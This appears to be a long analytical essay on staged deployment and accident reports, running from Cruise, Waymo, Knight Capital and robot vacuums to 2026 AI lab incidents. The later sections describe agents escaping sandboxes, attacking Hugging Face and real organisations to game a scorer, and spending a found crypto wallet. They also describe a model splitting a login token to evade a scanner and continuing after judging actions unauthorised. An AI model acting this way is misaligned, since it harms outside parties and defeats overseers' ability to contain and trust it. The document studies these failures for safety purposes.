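Cruise's staged programme ended much more abruptly, though its averages had also looked good. In April 2023 the company said that its cars had been in 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in a comparable setting over their first million driverless miles. That August, the Public Utilities Commission let it charge for rides across San Francisco at all hours. Eight days later, the DMV asked it to halve its fleet because of recent crashes, including one with a fire engine.

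On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, which it was programmed to respond to by pulling over, so the car moved towards the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually safer than blocking traffic after a minor bump, but the car should have stayed still with a person underneath it.

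The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on October 24, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. It also recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision. In 2024 it admitted giving NHTSA a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service that December.

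Cruise had a software fault that it could correct, as Waymo did later. The main difference was that regulators had less reason to trust Cruise afterwards, because it had left out the worst part of a crash. A regulator who lets a company expand its service based on evidence depends on the company to report the bad evidence too, so the omission cast doubt on Cruise's earlier figures and on any assurance that its cars were ready to return.

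### How well the stages worked

Waymo's freeway withdrawal is good evidence that staging can limit a new risk. Freeway driving was a separate permission that the company could withdraw in a day while its cars continued to carry passengers on city streets. Passengers lost some convenience, and nobody was hurt. Because Waymo owns every car, it can update the whole fleet in about two weeks. It also went back to an earlier stage, with specialists at the wheel for freeway tests outside California.

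Some of that was luck, because the cars entered lanes where people might have been working. Staging made the decision to use freeways reversible, but reversing it the next day would not have helped a worker whom a car had already hit at 60 miles an hour.

The stages worked much less well as a way to decide when the cars were ready. The cars had years of good results on city streets, and employees had been riding in them on freeways for almost two years before the public could, but they were still not prepared for coned-off freeway lanes. The return in June relied on software that had not solved the problem. A stricter requirement would have kept specialists at the wheel until the cars had handled several hundred varied closures, including temporary ones that aren't on any map.

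Waymo kept expanding elsewhere while its cars were entering closed freeway lanes. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company added nearly 250 square miles to its service in five areas within a week in late October. There is a case for the expansion because most of the new area presumably resembles streets where Waymo already has a strong record, and if the cars do prevent four in five injury crashes, delay would mean more injuries. But city streets have school buses, floods and police officers directing traffic, and the cars had recently made mistakes with all of them.

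California will lift the freeway ban when Waymo shows that its corrections work. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road conditions. These are the right things to test, but the announced terms don't specify how many closures the cars must handle or the highest acceptable failure rate, so the department will again have to decide what is good enough after seeing the results.

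## Accident reports from trading, home robots and AI agents

Reports of single accidents can show which limit failed and why, which an average failure rate does not, though they can't show how often a system fails. For example, investigators learned that a Cruise car might drive off with a person underneath by reconstructing one crash, not from the company's collision rate. The best-documented accidents in trading, home robotics and AI testing mostly involve one or more of four failures: nobody had set a limit, somebody had configured it wrongly, someone held a false belief about the surroundings, or someone skipped a stage.

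### Knight Capital

On the morning of August 1, 2012, a program called SMARS at the broker Knight Capital traded 397 million shares by mistake. SMARS had the narrow job of splitting "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's system into smaller "child" orders and sending those to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the accident back nine years.

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a feature of SMARS called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers.
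2. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail orders, which was due to open on August 1. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg.
4. From July 27, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked.
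5. On August 1, seven servers handled the retail orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer had a working counter.

SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. Other investors also traded at the wrong prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

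SMARS stayed within its domain, doing only the job it was built for, which was sending share orders to trading venues. Confining it to that job therefore did nothing to protect Knight. Such a narrow job should have made the hazards easy to list, with sending the same order repeatedly near the top, but Knight's compliance reviews never considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

Knight had also installed the code in stages. Stages test a system only if it does its new work during them, and Knight's servers had no retail orders to handle until the exchange's program opened on August 1, so the stages provided almost no evidence.

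The most important missing safeguard was an automatic block on orders once an account exceeded its position limit. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a limit of $2 million, which they passed in less than a second if they built up at a steady rate. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Its monitoring screen sent no alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. As the SEC concluded, a second technician checking the installation could have averted this accident, but an automatic block would have contained the losses from many other mistakes too.

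An internal system also sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned an error with Power Peg between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Once trading began, staff looked for the fault while SMARS kept sending orders. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The previous version included Power Peg, so those servers began sending bad orders too, even though going back to an earlier version is usually the cautious choice. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

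Ten months earlier, a Knight trading desk had lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices from leftover test data. The firm fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. In 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under its Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013).

### Robots in the home

Home robots have caused few well-documented injuries, and the best-known one was minor. In February 2015 the Guardian reported that a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea had sucked up the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, and that emergency workers had to free her. The robot was cleaning a floor in a home, as its maker intended. The mistake was to assume that anything on the floor was dirt or an obstacle. A maker that tested only in homes where people sleep in beds would probably not have found the problem.

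Journalists have documented privacy breaches better. MIT Technology Review reported in December 2022 that test versions of iRobot's Roomba had taken intimate photographs inside people's homes in 2020, including one of a woman on the toilet. iRobot sent the images to a contractor, Scale AI, to label objects in them for training the software, and some of the contractor's workers shared them in private social media groups. iRobot said that the testers had agreed to the recording and that the robots carried a label warning of it.

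A promise of confidentiality was meant to protect the images, but it failed because people far from the home could still copy them. Blurring people before the images left the house would have prevented most of the harm. The leak came from the test stage, which should have been the more cautious stage. Few homes had these robots, but the robots recorded more than the finished product would, so testing was more intrusive for those households.

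Outsiders have taken over robot vacuum cleaners too. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported in October 2024 that attackers had seized control of Ecovacs robots in several American cities that May. One robot shouted racist abuse at a family in Minnesota through its speaker, and another chased a dog. Security researchers had already shown that attackers could bypass the PIN meant to protect the camera. In February 2026 The Verge reported that a man who wanted to drive his DJI vacuum cleaner with a game controller found that he could reach about 7,000 others, including their cameras. DJI's servers had not properly checked which robots belonged to him. A fault like this in a shared server can affect every connected home at once, many more people than a single collision would harm.

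There is very little public data on injuries from home robots. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission estimates national injury totals for each type of product from the emergency department records of about 100 hospitals. Robot vacuum cleaners share a category with ordinary ones, so a researcher has to search the short description of each accident for a word like "robot". The commission also publishes consumer complaints. Neither source covers leaked images, and nobody publishes how many hours the robots run. Waymo must report even minor crashes to a federal regulator, but the maker of a home robot has no comparable duty to report every injury. A humanoid robot with arms could therefore be in thousands of homes before anyone could estimate how often it hurts people.

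### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. In the test, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the models without the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products, to measure the models' full ability. That left the sandbox as the main barrier, and it should have kept the agents from reaching the internet or contacting one another.

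The agents in the sandbox shared an internal service that supplied software packages and could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents used the service as a message board and exploited flaws in it to get online. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report says they ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

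METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides the best outside account. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Some agents abandoned their own tasks to run experiments for the group, which achieved things no single agent could have.

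OpenAI first said that the models were looking for the answers to the test, as Gold (2026) reported in *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company's servers*, but this explanation turned out to be incomplete. METR concluded that the agents attacked a real company mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to reconstruct the flags, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for getting a flag by the wrong method. OpenAI's scorer made no such check.

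Many of the agents had also received tasks that nobody could complete. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI lists the lack of a safe way to abandon such tasks as a cause. Doctronic's software can pass a difficult case to a physician, but these agents had no similar way to hand off a task. Letting them report that a task seemed impossible, without penalizing honest reports, would have removed much of the pressure to cheat.

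Clearer instructions might not have helped much, because METR found that the prompts already told agents to use only the intended flaw. Some agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, then carried on. This behaviour is stronger evidence of reward tampering than the engineered experiments that Bengio and colleagues cited in 2025, because nobody set out to produce it. But the agents did not come close to seizing control of their own reward, since they misunderstood the scorer and gained nothing.

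OpenAI had several chances to stop earlier.

- In late May, a team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but advised that the test could continue.
- On July 5, after the package service had crashed, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They closed the routes they knew about, and cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

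By July 8 the agents had a new message board. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident had not understood the importance of the earlier incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some of the signals could have led to an earlier response.

The restart is the clearest example of a skipped stage. OpenAI had repaired the faults it had found, but it had not established why agents kept looking for new ones or whether the repaired sandbox would contain them. A gate would have required both before any model from that family returned to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and announced it on July 16, but OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until July 20.

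### An open connection at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to examine its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations, with the earliest cases dating from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

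The test environments were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied them, so Claude did not have to break out. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access and that everything was a simulation. Each task was to find a hidden flag by breaking into another machine, and the instructions did not limit where Claude could look.

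Three models made the same initial mistake but behaved differently as evidence accumulated that their targets were real.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose website shared a name with the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the systems were real, but it did not stop for that reason. It reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
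- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. When it realised that the system had nothing to do with the exercise, it stopped.

Anthropic says these incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That is fair for most of what happened, because a model that believes it is in an exercise has little reason to refuse to take part. That reason does not excuse Opus 4.7, which kept going after it stopped believing it was in an exercise. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic rightly warns against inferring a trend from three uncontrolled cases.

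Several simple measures could have prevented the harm. Before each test, someone could have tried to reach an outside website from inside the sandbox. The instructions could have listed the systems that Claude was allowed to attack. Anthropic also says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked this behaviour. Both companies had turned off safeguards to measure dangerous abilities, which left them heavily dependent on their sandboxes. The Roomba testers were in a similar position, since the test version was less restricted than the one for sale.

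Google and Meta traced their own incidents to misconfigured tests, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. Meta's test, like Anthropic's, involved the supplier Irregular. A single supplier can pass similar mistakes to several customers, so the failures at Meta and Anthropic are not independent evidence of how well laboratories confine their models.

### Later discoveries, including a payment

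OpenAI has since searched its older records and found much more unauthorised agent activity. By early October it had warned more than 100 organisations, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that the review covers roughly 50 petabytes of data. In one case, agents uploaded 53 images from ChatGPT users to outside hosting sites. OpenAI couldn't notify the affected users because it had removed the link between the images and their accounts to protect privacy, as Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı* reports.

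In another case, on June 26, 2026, an agent running a GPT-5.6 Sol model found a cryptocurrency wallet and used it to buy something it needed for its task. According to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian summary of OpenAI's disclosures, the agent considered whether it had permission and concluded that it did because the wallet's details were public, and that the money was probably abandoned or would be stolen anyway. OpenAI discovered the purchase in September.

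This case is far less well documented than Knight's loss, and no recent accident with an AI trading agent has a public record as detailed as the SEC's. A spending limit on the agent's own account, the obvious safeguard for payment agents, would not have prevented the purchase, because the agent paid from somebody else's account. The developer would also have had to restrict which payment services the agent could reach.

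### Finding each kind of failure in advance

Most of these accidents combined several failures. The table gives the main ones.

| Case | What gave way | Kind of failure | What would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | A position limit that couldn't block orders | Limit missing | An automatic block on orders |
| Vacuum cleaner and hair | The belief that people are not lying on the floor | False assumption | Trials in homes where people sleep on the floor |
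| Roomba photographs | A promise of confidentiality | Limit missing | Blurring people before images left the home |
| Ecovacs takeovers | A PIN that attackers could bypass | Limit wrongly configured | Fixing the flaw that researchers had reported |
| OpenAI's agents | A sandbox with a shared service | Stage skipped | No restart until staff understood the earlier escape |
| Anthropic's agents | A sandbox connected to the internet | Limit wrongly configured, then a false assumption | Testing the connection first |

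Engineers need different checks to find missing limits and wrongly configured ones. They can find a missing limit by going through the list of hazards and asking what would automatically stop each one. Knight could have done this for SMARS in an afternoon. This review won't reveal a wrongly configured limit, so someone has to try to exceed it, for instance by sending an oversized order to a test system.

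False assumptions are harder to find because the people who design the tests usually share them. Anthropic and Irregular both believed the environments were closed, so neither had a reason to check. The best protection is a second safeguard that doesn't depend on the same assumption, such as a network monitor that raises an alarm at any outside connection.

Preventing a skipped stage depends more on authority than on engineering. On June 27, OpenAI's monitoring worked and the people who traced the alert did their job, but the company had no rule that unexplained behaviour of this kind must stop the test, whatever the staff on duty think of it.

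### Missing counts and hindsight

Accident reports rarely include the number of times the system ran without trouble, but Anthropic's does. Its three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had only about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. This rate is a poor guide to the next test, because four of the six runs involved a single badly named fictional company, and a different task or a more capable model could change the rate completely.

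Different sources can count the same accidents differently. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor with an AI-written summary, treats as one event what Anthropic counts as three incidents and six runs. Comparing companies by the number of entries in such databases would mostly measure how incidents were grouped into entries.

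The cases that become public are also a biased selection. Knight could not have hidden an accident that moved the prices of dozens of stocks. Anthropic discovered its incidents only when it searched for them, which it did because of OpenAI. Most of the 19 incidents on OpenAI's reporting page took place in May or June 2026, according to Financiarul, and the company often found or published them months later. The cluster may be due to a dangerous generation of models or to which records OpenAI has searched so far. A laboratory may have no reported incidents because it has not searched for any.

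Warnings seem more obvious in hindsight. Knight's 97 e-mails plainly pointed to the fault once people knew what Power Peg was, but staff did not routinely read such messages. Judging whether they should have reacted would require knowing how many similar messages had been false alarms. The same is true of OpenAI's June alert, though the case against OpenAI is stronger because its staff had investigated and found the message board.

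Investigators can also get things wrong or see only part of what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. METR's team had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. The analysing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR says these agents made errors and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and it could not rule out that they had lied. The transcripts were not fully reliable either, since in about 7% of them an agent had disguised a command it ran.

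OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report, though METR says that no redaction hid anything important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. The scope was a larger restriction, because it excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's handling of the affair. METR could therefore explain in detail how the agents behaved after July 7, but not why OpenAI had restarted the tests. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations that would trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and check whether the developer's remedies address them. METR needed OpenAI's permission to investigate, whereas the National Transportation Safety Board did not need Waymo's permission to investigate why a car had passed a school bus in Austin.

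## Staged release of general-purpose models

AI companies also decide for themselves when a general-purpose model is ready for more users. They can't widen its use as Waymo did when it added freeways to city streets, because such a model has no single domain. The same person may use it to prepare a tax return and later ask it to break into a server. Developers instead stage the release by giving the model to a few chosen users first, withholding some functions from most people, or starting with strict safeguards and loosening them later.

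Releasing a model in stages provides a different sort of evidence from expanding where self-driving cars operate. Engineers could name many of the new conditions on freeways, such as closed lanes, before the cars drove there. When a developer gives the same model to more people, the requests change, and nobody can list the new ones in advance.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but declined to release it in full. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cites concerns that people might use the model to generate fake news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI released a much smaller version, then three larger ones over the next nine months.

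| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported at that step |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Fear of misuse, and a promise to discuss the strategy again in six months |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse |

Between releases, OpenAI shared the larger versions of GPT-2 with outside researchers and watched online forums for signs of misuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, report that people with little technical understanding discussed misusing the model, but that this discussion had died down by mid-May. They acknowledge that they could not observe skilled groups, such as those backed by states, so the finding of little misuse applies mostly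 to amateurs.

OpenAI listed the factors it would weigh before each step, such as how easily people could use a model and how soon others would build one. It set no thresholds, so a discouraging result did not have to stop a release. In August, OpenAI estimated that a practical detector of machine-written text would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. By November, its own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output. OpenAI released the model even though it acknowledged that this rate was too low for a detector working alone.

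Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The largest model scored 6.91, the next largest 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the largest model. But if a developer compares each version only with the one before, small increases can add up to a large one. The same can happen with medical devices when each product needs only to resemble an earlier one.

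Other developers had released larger models by then, and OpenAI said it finished the plan partly to give the field a test case. From the start, some researchers had called the staging a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The digital rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up. Nine months with little sign of misuse can't settle the argument, because the result would be much the same whether the delay had prevented misuse or GPT-2 had never been very dangerous.

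### A pause in internal use

By 2026, developers often released a model to their own staff first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. This model often kept trying when its sandbox blocked it, whereas earlier models had stopped.

In one case, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The experiment's public instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so the model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and submitted its results to GitHub. In another case, a scanner detected a login token and blocked the model. The model split the token into two pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never processed the whole token.

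OpenAI paused access. It wrote new tests based on these failures, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions instead of each action separately. When it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low in severity. That rating seems too lenient for one of them, a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which did no damage because it timed out.

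Even so, this is the best example in the 2026 records of a stage working as intended. Staff saw a problem that earlier tests had missed, few people were exposed to it, and the company changed the model and its safeguards before restoring limited access. Several weeks later, OpenAI had seen no serious evasion. The replay was a limited test, however, because it mainly checked whether the safeguards could catch failures that OpenAI already knew about. The company also couldn't undo everything the model had done. It quickly closed the GitHub submission, but six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cited it.

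OpenAI published this account on July 20, the day it connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's monitoring had concentrated on internal use and large training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. Careful staging in one part of the company did not protect against a test in another part.

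### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities, sets a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

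On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached this level and that its safeguards were now good enough for release.

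The release began on September 3 with a limited set of organisations. Paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow "over the coming days", according to the launch text quoted in *GPT-6 Astra* (Willison, 2026). Only the advanced cybersecurity functions had a slower schedule. A small group of testers received them first, and wider access was to follow through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for defensive security work.

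A few days is enough to notice that a product is broken but not to measure how often a rare harm occurs. Suppose one task in 100,000 ends in a serious unauthorised action. If the first organisations ran 10,000 tasks in total, they would have had only about a 10% chance of seeing one.

The case for releasing Astra therefore rested mainly on tests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built traps from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face attack, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56% of these tests, while Astra did not try in any.

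The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same two models before Astra's release and got the opposite ranking. In its simulations, Astra completed an unauthorised attack through the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and took it anyway.

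Both results could be accurate. AISI counted completed attacks, which depend on skill as well as willingness, and Astra is the more skilled model. AISI had also turned off OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra may have behaved differently if it suspected a simulation. But a model that avoids every trap modelled on one famous incident may still misbehave in a different setting. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to acknowledge that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

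### The shelved update

On September 28 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what it had done (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, did not name the evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

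The fault may have come from an improvement to the model. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent with difficult tasks and preventing unauthorised behaviour. Persistence had also caused the trouble with the long-horizon model.

This is strong evidence that internal tests can stop a release, because OpenAI gave up a planned product in a competitive market. However, it gave up less than it might seem, because the next day it released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that it described as having "near-Astra intelligence" for coding and other professional work. The two decisions are consistent if Sol behaved better, since the objection was to the other model's behavior, not its ability.

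Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after shelving its predecessor, GPT-6.1. Developers, as well as subscribers on several paid plans, could use it that day, according to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Outsiders can't check whether 6.2 passed the two evaluations that 6.1 failed, because those evaluations remain unnamed.

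### Restricted first access elsewhere

Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 to selected cybersecurity partners. Its Fairwind programme vets each organisation, admits only approved teams and forbids them to share their access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Tulsee Doshi, who leads the product, said that starting with these partners gave Google more confidence and gave defenders early access to the model. Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled* reports that thousands of Google employees were already using it.

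The restriction lasted about two weeks. Google then opened Argon to developers, businesses and paying subscribers, and reported that the model had raised its engineers' agent-written code submissions by more than 35% and cut reversals of those submissions by nearly a third, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. These productivity figures don't measure how well Argon resists misuse, which was the reason for caution.

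Anthropic had restricted access to its Mythos model before either company acted, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes OpenAI's approach as echoing that release. In November, OpenAI also restricted a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that a small vetted group received it, while every customer in the same security programme received the older GPT-5.6 Cyber. This kept the general public one version behind the specialists and most specialists one version behind a few, which is the closest match to how OpenAI staged GPT-2.

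### Criteria and judges

| Model | Criterion stated beforehand | Who judged | Finding before the next step | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Factors to weigh, no thresholds | OpenAI, with partners' research | Little visible misuse | Larger versions |
| Long-horizon model | None given | OpenAI | Evasion of its sandbox | Pause, then limited access with monitoring |
| GPT-6 Astra | A threshold for stricter safeguards, no figure for release | OpenAI | Critical cyber ability | Delay, then release within days to paying users |
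| GPT-6.1 Astra | A "bar", with no published figure | OpenAI | Worse results on two safety evaluations | No release |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Sufficient robustness, no figure | Google | Productivity gains | Wider access after two weeks |

None of these cases has a published pass mark like those in Utah's psychiatric and acne pilots. The Critical threshold is the most exact criterion, but it determines when a model needs stronger protection. OpenAI still has to judge whether that protection is enough. According to *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026), Google would widen access to Argon once it was convinced that the model was robust.

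One numerical rule has been tested in public. In August OpenAI said that if a monitor flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On September 20 an agent in a training run that should have been offline reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. Unless that alert fell below the highest priority, OpenAI missed its deadline by about two hours. It then suspended training, testing and other tool use for its most capable models, and by November it had resumed training with internet access cut off. The incident clearly changed OpenAI's next step, even though the rule apparently hadn't worked as written.

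Governments took part only when companies chose to involve them. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it was delaying Astra, and Google joined a voluntary federal review before wider release. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, by contrast, could order Waymo off the freeways.

### What early users can reveal

Staging has two main advantages. Fewer people are exposed when a problem appears, and defenders can repair their systems before attackers get the same tool. GPT-6 Cyber provides some evidence for the second. OpenAI says that its researchers used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, has begun releasing fixes. The researchers also developed working attacks on 588 previously unknown flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. A head start helps only if repairs reach people's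 machines before attackers learn of the flaws. The two weeks of Argon's restricted stage are not long for a hospital that has to test each update.

A clean record among vetted users is poor evidence about misuse, because vetting is meant to keep out the people likely to attempt it. If one member of the public in 10,000 would try to use a model for extortion, 200 customers chosen at random would have about a 2% chance of including such a person, and 200 security companies chosen for their good reputation would have a lower chance. A clean record is much better evidence about accidents, such as an agent exceeding its instructions, because they can happen to honest users too, but experts may notice and stop mistakes that an ordinary customer would miss.

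*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose a model's early users. The board could pick a wider range of users than the developer would, and auditors would have less reason to fear losing access if they published something unflattering. It would still have to exclude criminals, so the early release would not show how they might misuse the model. Hired attackers can reveal some of this misuse, though they may not think of what real attackers will try.

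Staging release by user group also starts too late to address some dangers. OpenAI says its staff used Astra for weeks before launch, and it accepts that internal development becomes riskier as models improve. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, before any customer could misuse them.

Competition can shorten the stages, although OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 shows that competitive pressure doesn't always prevail. GPT-2's stages took nine months, Argon's two weeks and Astra's only days, but the companies' reasons for hurrying are not public, and hosted models are easier to withdraw than GPT-2 was. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them.

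A developer can withdraw a hosted model, but not one whose weights (the numbers that make it work) are public. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights. Someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The paper also notes that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. If a later stage of release depends on the results of such research, the weights have to stay secret until the research is finished.

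### The strength of the records

Developers wrote nearly all of these records, and chose what to count and when to publish. Companies have reason to describe a pause as proof that their method works, as OpenAI did in July, and less reason to write about cases where they saw a warning and carried on. AISI's tests of Astra are the main outside check, and their results differed from OpenAI's on which model was more likely to overstep.

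Staged releases also lack a comparison group. Nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released all of GPT-2 in February 2019, or had given every paying customer Astra's full cyber abilities on the first day. This is less of a problem for GPT-6.1, because the decision to shelve it clearly followed from the tests, but how much harm the model would have done is still unknown.

Companies could measure some of the benefits of staged release. When more security teams qualify for a restricted model than the first stage can hold, the developer could give a randomly chosen half access a month early, then compare how many serious flaws each half repaired that month. This would measure how much early access helps defenders, but not whether the delay hinders attackers, because attackers would not be part of the experiment.

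## Combining narrow systems into more general ones

A developer who wants broad ability without relying on one general-purpose model could join several narrow systems, each with its own evidence of safety, so that together they do more than any one of them. This is called composition. A robot that can manage medicines, pay for shopping and carry things would be far more useful than three separate devices. But most of the evidence about each system would come from using it alone, so the developer would need a reason to believe that the evidence still holds once the systems start sending each other requests.

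### Drexler's two proposals

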